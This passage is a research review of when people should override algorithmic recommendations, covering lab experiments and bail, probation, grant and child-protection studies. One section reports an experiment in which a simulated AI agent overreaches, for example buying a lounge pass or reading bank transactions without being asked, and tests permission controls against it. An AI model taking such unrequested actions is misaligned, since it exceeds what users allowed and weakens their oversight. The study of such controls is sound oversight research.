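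These figures allow a rough estimate of when letting people adjust a model reduces error. If the model's error in the experiment was 80 bicycles, people who refused it were wrong by about 180 on average. Letting everyone see the predictions and change them freely added about 20 to the model's error. Offering a model that nobody could change added nothing for people who accepted it, but about 100 for people who refused. Free adjustment was therefore more accurate unless at least 80% of people would have accepted the model unchanged.

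When an office requires its officials to use a decision tree, letting them override it brings no gain from wider use. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied a situation closer to this one. They gave 292 people in Switzerland the same test-score task, but participants chose between forecasts from a model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the forecast they received, while the other could change it as much as they liked.

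Participants in this experiment showed little sign of algorithm aversion. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 66% chose to use the model, and letting participants change the forecasts raised this share by 7 percentage points. It also made the forecasts slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points compared with 17.4, but participants who could make changes were more confident in the forecasts they submitted.

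### Catching the errors of a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a readable model makes it easier to notice when the model is wrong, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first experiment, people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment, its size and number of bathrooms, or eight facts. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the predicted price, and others saw only the predicted price. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

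Participants who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them. They were also worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. The model's predictions were far too high for some unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and participants who saw the model's workings stayed closer to these predictions than those who saw only the result.

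The researchers had expected the opposite. People who had just worked out the model's answer may have stuck to it when giving their own, or the detail on the screen may have distracted them from the odd apartment. Later experiments are consistent with both explanations. When participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the model's prediction, people who saw the workings no longer did worse. The disadvantage also disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual.

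This suggests that a readable policy may not lead to good overrides, but the finding may not apply fully to short decision trees. Participants saw a sum that covered every apartment, whereas an official reads only the few conditions that decided one case. The participants were also judging prices, not checking whether particular facts were true. It would still be sensible for the grant office's software to highlight unusual combinations, such as an applicant with almost no income and 80,000 in savings.

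In the bicycle experiment, half of the participants saw charts of how the model used each fact. They chose the model slightly more often than the other half (63.9% compared with 60.2%) and made slightly smaller errors (109 compared with 116), but both differences could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on errors. They showed the charts only once, before the predictions began, and did not check whether anyone had studied them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations that accompany each case.

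### Choosing which cases to override

Participants in the Swiss experiment changed forecasts with large errors (at least 26 points) about as often as those with small errors, 60% of the time compared with 64%. When they changed a forecast, they moved it by an average of 9.6 points if the error was large and 11.3 points if it was small.

Participants had the same nine facts as the model, which makes this result less surprising. A forecast is badly wrong when a student's facts are misleading, and those facts probably misled the participants too. The experiment cannot show how well an official would do with information the model lacks.

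In the bicycle experiment, 68 participants made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. About 165 people saw the predictions and were free to change them, so only about two in five of these did better than the model. Bohlen and colleagues take this result as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings, but someone who made small changes at random would do better than the model almost half the time. To show that some participants had real skill, the researchers would need to test whether the same people beat the model again on new cases.

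People may also override a model more readily for some groups than for others. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied this using risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, with paid workers on Mechanical Turk as participants. The main result, as summarised by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, was that participants agreed with the score more when it rated a black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. If, for example, a score wrongly rated 100 black and 100 white defendants as high risk, and people corrected 10 of the first group and 20 of the second, 90 black and 80 white defendants would keep the wrong rating, even though the score had made the same number of errors for each group.

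A score can also change how people weigh goals. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many government decisions must balance lower risk against other aims, such as the defendant's freedom in bail decisions. If a score makes people focus on risk, their predictions can improve while their decisions get worse. The abstract of a NeurIPS talk, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants became more averse to risk when they saw such scores, for both bail and loans. In the grant office, a decision tree that displayed the probability of a wrongful payment could make officials forget the harm of a wrongful refusal.

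### Standing rules for AI agents

In the experiments so far, people reacted to one result at a time. They could instead write rules in advance, when they have more time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering email and booking travel. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated agent through a scripted day with 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for. These overreaching actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

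Yan compared three ways of controlling the agent:

- *Approving every action.* The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Screening by a model.* A language model had sorted the actions in advance. Eight went ahead automatically, and the participant decided the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- *Standing rules.* Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

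An "ask" rule requires the agent to refer the decision to the user. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action they had to decide on.

| | Approving every action | Screening by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
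| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than those with a screening model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the first difference was statistically reliable. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so no group blocked overreach simply by blocking everything.

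The rules partly explain the result. Participants could have settled all 140 decisions in advance but chose "ask" for 114 of them.

| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach it applied to | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. The other 15 went ahead under an "allow" rule without anyone looking at them.

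### Why "ask" only postpones the decision

A rule that says "ask" determines who will decide and when, but leaves the decision open. It blocks overreach only when the user says no, which happened a third of the time in this experiment, while a "never" rule always blocks it. An "ask" rule also postpones the difficult choice, probably to a worse moment. Someone writing the rules can consider whether an agent should ever read private messages, but by the time the request arrives, the agent is halfway through a task and has a specific, apparently helpful reason to read them.

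"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. The tasks required some spending, sending and deleting, so "never" would have blocked useful work in those categories. But both actions that involved private information were overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. They then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If they had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 53% of all overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any required action. That is about as much overreach as the group with a screening model blocked. However, the participants did not know which requests were coming.

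It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so many requests. Some of the difference in approval rates arises because those who chose "never" did not receive the requests they would have refused. But this cannot explain why rule writers blocked a smaller share of overreach, because that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Approval fatigue seems an unlikely cause in this experiment, because the participants who were asked to approve every action received the most requests but approved the smallest share of overreach. Yan still considers it a possible danger in longer use, when people who receive one request after another may start approving them without much thought. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not test this and says the data cannot identify the cause.

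Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, which could have distorted the comparison, but excluding them widened the gaps to 25 and 19 points. A more serious concern is that approving overreach may not have been a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of participants in each group let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. When Yan compared the results with preferences that participants had stated beforehand, the rules group matched them about as well as the group with a screening model. The rules offered weaker protection against unrequested actions, but they may have given users just as much of what they wanted. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much a system blocks.

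Real agents add another source of error because software has to decide which category an action belongs to. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and it stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When Yan sent doubtful cases to the user, the share it failed to stop fell to 11%, but the share of allowable tools that the system interrupted rose to 7%.

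Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests an "ask" rule will produce, and offering narrower rules once a pattern appears. Someone who always approves messages to one colleague could allow those automatically and still decide about new recipients.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Participants in Yan's experiment gave their approvals after seeing what the agent proposed, and a proposal can influence the person who is supposed to check it. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated result even when it is wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite a drug-prescribing study in which false computer warnings increased prescribing errors by 56.9%. One proposed remedy is to make people decide for themselves before they see the computer's decision.

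Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged whether three defendants were guilty on the basis of witness statements. They could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. An invented AI system also gave a verdict, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgment of their own. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI verdict and confirmed or changed it. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, the results were:

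| | AI verdict first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 37% | 66% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI verdict | 34% | 43% |

People judged much better before they saw the wrong verdict. After seeing it, many who had been right changed their answer, and the remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. The AI verdict was wrong in three of the cases. When participants confirmed or changed the AI verdicts, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three, compared with 30% of the others.

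Few people accepted the wrong verdict. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, 58 chose the right answer, and 67 chose "medium". The AI verdict made these 67 unsure rather than convinced. An official who must either grant or refuse has no middle option, and the experiment does not show what that group would have chosen without one.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants' predictions were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final answer. Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment on food choices, in which people who decided first did better when the AI was wrong, though they still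 showed some automation bias. The design of the last step may matter. In their own experiment, Agudo and colleagues showed participants the AI's verdict with buttons to confirm or modify it, so even people who had already given their own answer started from the AI's. Asking them whether to keep or change their own decision might have produced a different result.

An official's first judgment is useful if the office keeps it, whatever the final decision. Agudo and colleagues recommend that people decide first, use the AI for a second opinion, and refer disagreements to a third party. A grant official could record her decision before the software shows the tree's, and a colleague could settle the cases where they differ. Doing this for every application would mean reading every file, but caseworkers already read the files at leaves C and D, so it would add little work there beyond settling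 disagreements.

### From short experiments to years of casework

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, not officials. Agudo and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work by Green and Chen, which they say found that laypeople and professionals behave alike in such tasks. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) notes that laboratory tasks simplify the information real judges have, and that judges often override risk scores. Results from people who see only a short list of facts may therefore underestimate what an experienced official with fuller information can add.

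The stakes were also low. In the second test-score study, perfect forecasting earned a bonus of 50 cents. The apartment experiment paid everyone $2.50 regardless of performance, and Yan paid everyone $10. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help, and found that about four in ten mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. It warns that money can replace the importance of the decision as the main motive. A participant on a flat fee earns most per hour by agreeing quickly, which could exaggerate automation bias. A bonus for accuracy removes that incentive but makes the participant unlike an official, who earns the same salary either way and may worry more about complaints, delays or the applicant.

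The error rates were also artificial. The invented AI was wrong in a third of cases, and seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach. At leaves A and B of the grant office's tree, only one decision in fifteen is wrong. Officials who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully, so they could do worse than the participants in these experiments. The evidence that Agudo's participants mostly noticed that something was wrong is particularly hard to apply to such an office, because the witness statements had been chosen to make the right verdict obvious.

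Finally, the experiments were short. The bicycle task took about 20 minutes and Yan's took 11, while a grant official might use the same tree for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. People may come to trust a system too much, start ignoring its warnings (alert fatigue), or gradually learn when it is reliable.

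Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of a system at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the change when people first use the system. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have used it all along and people using it for the first time. Suppose the tree makes new users right in 4 more cases out of 100, but officials who have used it for a year are right in 6 fewer cases than new users. The tree lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points in the long run, although a short experiment would have shown a gain of 4.

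Many trials randomize, case by case, whether a person gets the system's help. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a wrong estimate of the system's effect, because people carry habits from the assisted cases into the unassisted ones. They propose randomizing people instead of cases, so that some always have the system, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Data from the people who stop also show whether using the system has changed how well they decide without it. The grant office could run such a trial by introducing its tree to a few randomly chosen officials each month and later withdrawing it from some of them. It would then learn whether officials who are used to the tree can still decide applications when the office has to switch it off.

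## What overrides did in courts and probation

The case against overrides predates these experiments. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' judgment with simple formulas for predicting behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he found, the formula did as well or better. Cohen and colleagues note that more than 60 years of research since then has supported this finding.

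Meehl thought people should sometimes override the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should now predict that he will stay at home. The broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to verify, too rare for the formula to include, and strong enough to reduce the 90% chance to almost zero. Most new facts are weaker. If the professor had a cold, his chance of going might fall to 70%, and someone who predicted that he would stay at home would still usually be wrong. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so fewer than half of their overrides are correct.

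### The missing outcomes of people in jail

Courts are a natural place to test this claim, but their records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial and a judge detains them all. The judge was right about those who would have missed court or committed a crime if released, but the records cannot show whether there were 60 of them or 6, because all 100 were in jail.

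Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced this problem with 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Guessing how the detained defendants would have behaved did not help, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all those defendants were assumed to behave well or all were assumed to behave badly.

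Their solution relies on the court's rota, which made it largely a matter of chance which judge a defendant got. It has three steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, plot the share released against the share of those released who then missed court or got arrested. Extend the line through these points to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Because the judges had similar defendants, the end of the line estimates how the whole group would have behaved.
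2. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and correct for luck in small samples.

Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from strictness. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends, but always picks those with the highest risk scores, will have the same misconduct rate as an equally strict algorithm. Only judges who rank defendants differently can do better or worse.

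The method is less reliable the further the line has to extend past the release rate of the most lenient judge. That distance is short for defendants with low scores, because many judges released nearly all of them, but it is longer for the riskiest defendants. When Angelova and colleagues stopped the line there and allowed for any outcome beyond it, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

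### How the bail judges' overrides turned out

The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding 18% of its recommendations overall. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

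Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, or about 300 extra incidents a year. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 40% to nearly all judges.

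The study's averages also allow a rough use of the override formula. Count a decision as wrong if it releases someone who then misbehaves, or detains someone who would have behaved. For every 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| | Following every recommendation | Judges' actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 840 | 830 |
| Released, then misbehaved | 116 | 132 |
| Detained, but would have behaved | 129 | 155 |
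| Wrong decisions | 245 | 287 |

The overrides added 42 wrong decisions, so accuracy fell by 4.2 points. With an override rate of 18%, the formula implies that about 38% of the overrides were correct. Uncertainty in the algorithm's misconduct rate alone gives a range of about 30% to 46%, all below half. The judges made more errors of both kinds than the algorithm, so the overrides would still have made decisions worse overall if one kind of error were weighted more heavily.

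Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of incidents would still have risen, from 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would have been free.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This does not seem to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (correlation 0.64). To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into those who were very likely worse than the algorithm and the rest. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points, and the second lowered it by 1.5.

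Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same risk scores. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference to which group a person was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, perhaps because police work trains people to decide fast.

The researchers then built a program to imitate each group of judges, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their imitation and the others did worse than theirs. The difference must come mainly from facts the algorithm lacked, which the researchers call private information. The written report contained several of these facts, such as whether the defendant had a telephone or an address in another state. The weaker judges more often detained people because of these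 two facts, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more lenient than the better judges towards defendants with warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to other people.

Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant cases. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money.

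Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision, which may have helped defendants stay out of trouble. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot set conditions, but a court could combine its recommendations with better ones.

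Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would make misconduct only about 0.3 points lower than if every judge followed it. The group averages imply that the better judges handled about a fifth of the cases. Most of the policy's benefit would come from making the other judges follow the algorithm. The court would also struggle to identify the better judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rely on, even after three years. Teaching judges which facts matter, or adding those facts to the algorithm, would not require anyone to rank the judges.

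### Aims other than preventing misconduct

A common defence of overrides is that judges have to consider more than whether someone will get arrested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention deterrence and retribution among these other considerations. A judge who sends a man to prison because his crime was terrible has not made a bad prediction, even if the man would never have reoffended.

The defence is much weaker for these bail decisions, because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

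The less accurate judges also did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial equality, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. About a third of all judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct more equally than the algorithm did. Some judges may have had private aims that no test covered, such as sparing parents of young children. The law did not allow judges to pursue such aims, though people who think the law is too narrow may not see doing so as a failing.

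The defence of overrides is much stronger for sentencing. A study that counts only rearrests cannot show that a judge's sentence was wrong when the law also requires the judge to consider what the offender deserves. The same caution applies to the grant office, where an official may reasonably override the tree for a purpose it was not built to serve. The office would need to name that purpose first, or officials could excuse any mistaken override by citing a purpose afterwards.

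### Risk levels in federal probation

Cohen and colleagues' 2020 study of federal probation covered 259,571 people whom officers assessed for risk between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode 10.6% of the risk levels, raising the level in about 99% of those cases. Slightly over half of the overrides were policy overrides, mostly for sex offences, and the rest were discretionary.

Probation avoids the selective labels problem because everyone in the study was living in the community and could be arrested. The table shows how many people with overrides were arrested again within two years, grouped first by their original level and then by the level the officer chose.

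| Risk level | People at this level originally | People at this level after override | Rearrested, by original level | Rearrested, by level after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The original levels separated people well by rearrest rate, except for the 33 people at the highest level. After the overrides, people at the moderate and high levels had the same rearrest rate. Researchers measure how well a tool separates people with the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who is later arrested than to one who is not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that common pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73. For people with overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67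 to 0.56. It fell most for sex offences, from 0.66 to 0.51, because officers moved 93% of these people to the highest level and so hardly distinguished between them. Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

The override formula applies to these data only if each move to the highest level counts as a forecast of rearrest. Counted that way, officers made 17,001 forecasts, 17% of which were right, and accuracy across all 259,571 people fell by 4.3 percentage points. This measure is harsh on the officers, because most people whose own scores put them at the highest level also avoid arrest. It is fairer to compare the two groups' rearrest rates, which the researchers' statistical model implies are about 39% for people whose scores put them at the highest level and about 19% for those whom officers moved there.

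The officers' reasons help explain the poor results. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool already scored, so few involved a decisive fact the tool didn't consider.

The direction of the overrides cannot fully explain why prediction got worse. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and prediction still got worse. Cohen and colleagues would still keep overrides. Officers who could not override might enter false answers to get the level they wanted, or supervise people more closely than the level required. Both would be harder to detect than a recorded override.

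### When an override changes the outcome

People with raised risk levels may also have had few arrests because closer supervision kept them out of trouble. Suppose an officer correctly predicts that 30 of 100 people will reoffend, supervises them all closely, and prevents 13 of the offences. The records will show 17 arrests, and the officer will seem to have exaggerated the danger.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures count the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal however much the supervision had helped. Cohen's earlier study of federal probation used a better test. It compared people with and without overrides who had the same original level, and found similar rearrest rates. Either the officers had spotted no extra danger and the supervision made little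 difference, or they had spotted some and the supervision cancelled it out.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) favours the more hopeful explanation. It studied people on parole in Georgia, where an algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Among 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and lighter for 941. The three-year arrest rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower after stricter overrides than when officers followed the algorithm, and not significantly different after lighter ones.

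If stricter supervision caused the whole difference, officers prevented one person's rearrest for every 13 to 19 stricter overrides. The lighter overrides would also be useful, since they saved officers' time without more people getting arrested. Researchers who checked only whether the levels officers chose predicted arrests would miss both benefits.

However, the study does not show that supervision was the cause. Assamidanov and Powell say officers were assigned to parolees at random, but they compare parolees who received an override with those who did not, and the officers chose who received one. A stronger design would compare everyone assigned to officers who often override with everyone assigned to officers who seldom do.

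The researchers argue that the true benefit is probably even larger, because officers chose stricter supervision for people they considered dangerous. Those people did have more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime (an average of 1.3 drug arrests, compared with 1.9 for people whose officers followed the algorithm). They may therefore have been less likely to be arrested whatever the officers did. One of the two researchers also works for the department whose officers made the overrides. For these reasons, the evidence from Georgia is weaker than the evidence on bail, but it raises a question that the bail and federal probation studies leave open, which is how much an override changes what happens next.

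### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

In all these studies, people overrode recommendations that were already in place. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined what happened when Kentucky first introduced recommendations. Judges there had long been able to learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that defendants rated low or moderate risk not have to pay money bail to leave jail. The algorithm stayed the same. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

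The law created a natural experiment by changing the recommendation for some defendants and not others. High risk began at a score of 14, so Albright compared people just below that score with people just above it. Those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law, and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of people just above the cut-off who avoided money bail. Some judges may have ignored the risk ratings until the law made them part of every call. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

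Most of the judges already had the algorithm's prediction, so new information cannot explain much of the change. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less costly for the judge. In her model, a judge compares two costs:

- money bail: the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to the judge of detaining someone;
- no money bail: the chance of misconduct × the blame the judge will face for it.

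Suppose a defendant has a 40% chance of being unable to pay and a 10% chance of misconduct. If the judge assigns a loss of 2 to detention and 10 to being blamed for misconduct, the expected loss is 0.8 for money bail and 1.0 for leniency, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, the loss from blame might fall to 7. The expected loss from leniency is then 0.7, and the judge chooses it, although the defendant is no less likely to misbehave. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* proposes a similar model, in which a recommendation becomes a default and the decision-maker incurs a loss by departing from it.

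The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Albright could not observe blame directly. Judges may also have complied because the recommendation came from the legislature and they considered it their duty to follow it. The experiment shows that decisions became more lenient, but it does not show that they became more accurate.

Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. She also suggests that this fear could explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after a violent crime in an unrelated case. If those judges detained more people to protect themselves, rather than because they misjudged the risk, training in prediction would not have prevented the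 extra detentions.

The override rate is a poor measure of how often people think an algorithm is wrong. In Kentucky, judges required money bail in about half of the cases where the recommendation was against it, and they needed only a few words to override it. Some probably had good reasons, and others may have thought money bail was safer for themselves. An organisation that wants honest overrides should ensure that officials face the same consequences when a case goes wrong, whether they followed the policy or departed from it for a documented reason.

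## What overrides did in child protection, hospitals and student advising

Most of the bail judges and probation officers predicted worse than the tools they overrode. Overrides have a better record in child protection and a mixed one in hospitals. Their record in student advising is unclear because researchers have studied what advisers know more than whether the advisers were right.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

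In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches county records on the family and predicts whether each child will be removed from home and whether the hotline will get another call about the child. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest one. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still close the report if a supervisor approves.

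Some of the early scores were wrong because a fault made database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have a short one. Most of the errors were small, but they allowed a test that would be unethical to set up on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score on the worker's screen with the score the tool should have shown, using data on 11,802 reports.

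Workers' decisions often matched the correct score, even though they had never seen it. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then visited the families and opened cases for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. So the workers had picked out families who the investigators thought needed help.

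Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the top scores, an exaggerated score made little difference to what they did. A later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, re-examined the data using regression and found a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when closing a report required a supervisor's approval, although workers still overrode most of these scores.

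This doesn't show that workers noticed the fault, because a worker who ignored the screen and relied on the call and the family's records would also have agreed with the correct score more often than with the wrong one. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether, since the investigation rate for families with a correct removal score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71% after it arrived. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several, which limited the damage when it was wrong.

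### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Many people worried that the tool would send investigators to black families more often than necessary. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares what workers did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk. Its counts also show the effect of a stricter rule of investigating only children with the mandatory label.

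| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only children with the mandatory label | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Workers investigated fewer children than a rule of investigating every high-risk child would have required, and that alone could narrow the gap. But it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because under the stricter rule far fewer children would be investigated than the workers chose to investigate, and the gap would still be larger.

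One reason may be that the tool counts old records, while workers give them less weight. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a short account of the study, describes a worker who looked through criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that someone's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

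The study cannot show whether the workers were more accurate than the tool. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county supplied better data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also note that an investigation can change the outcome the tool predicts, and that workers were not trying to predict the same things as the tool.

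The table shows that the tool hardly changed the workers' own racial gap, and Fogliato and colleagues also found no effect. But in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the gap narrowed. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, counting reports rather than children and following the county for longer. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a black child than one about a white child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

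The gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, by 6 points. The county investigates most of these reports by default unless a supervisor agrees to close them. In the yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply when the county began using the tool and then widened again, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. This suggests that making overrides harder helped, although the score and the default began together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool.

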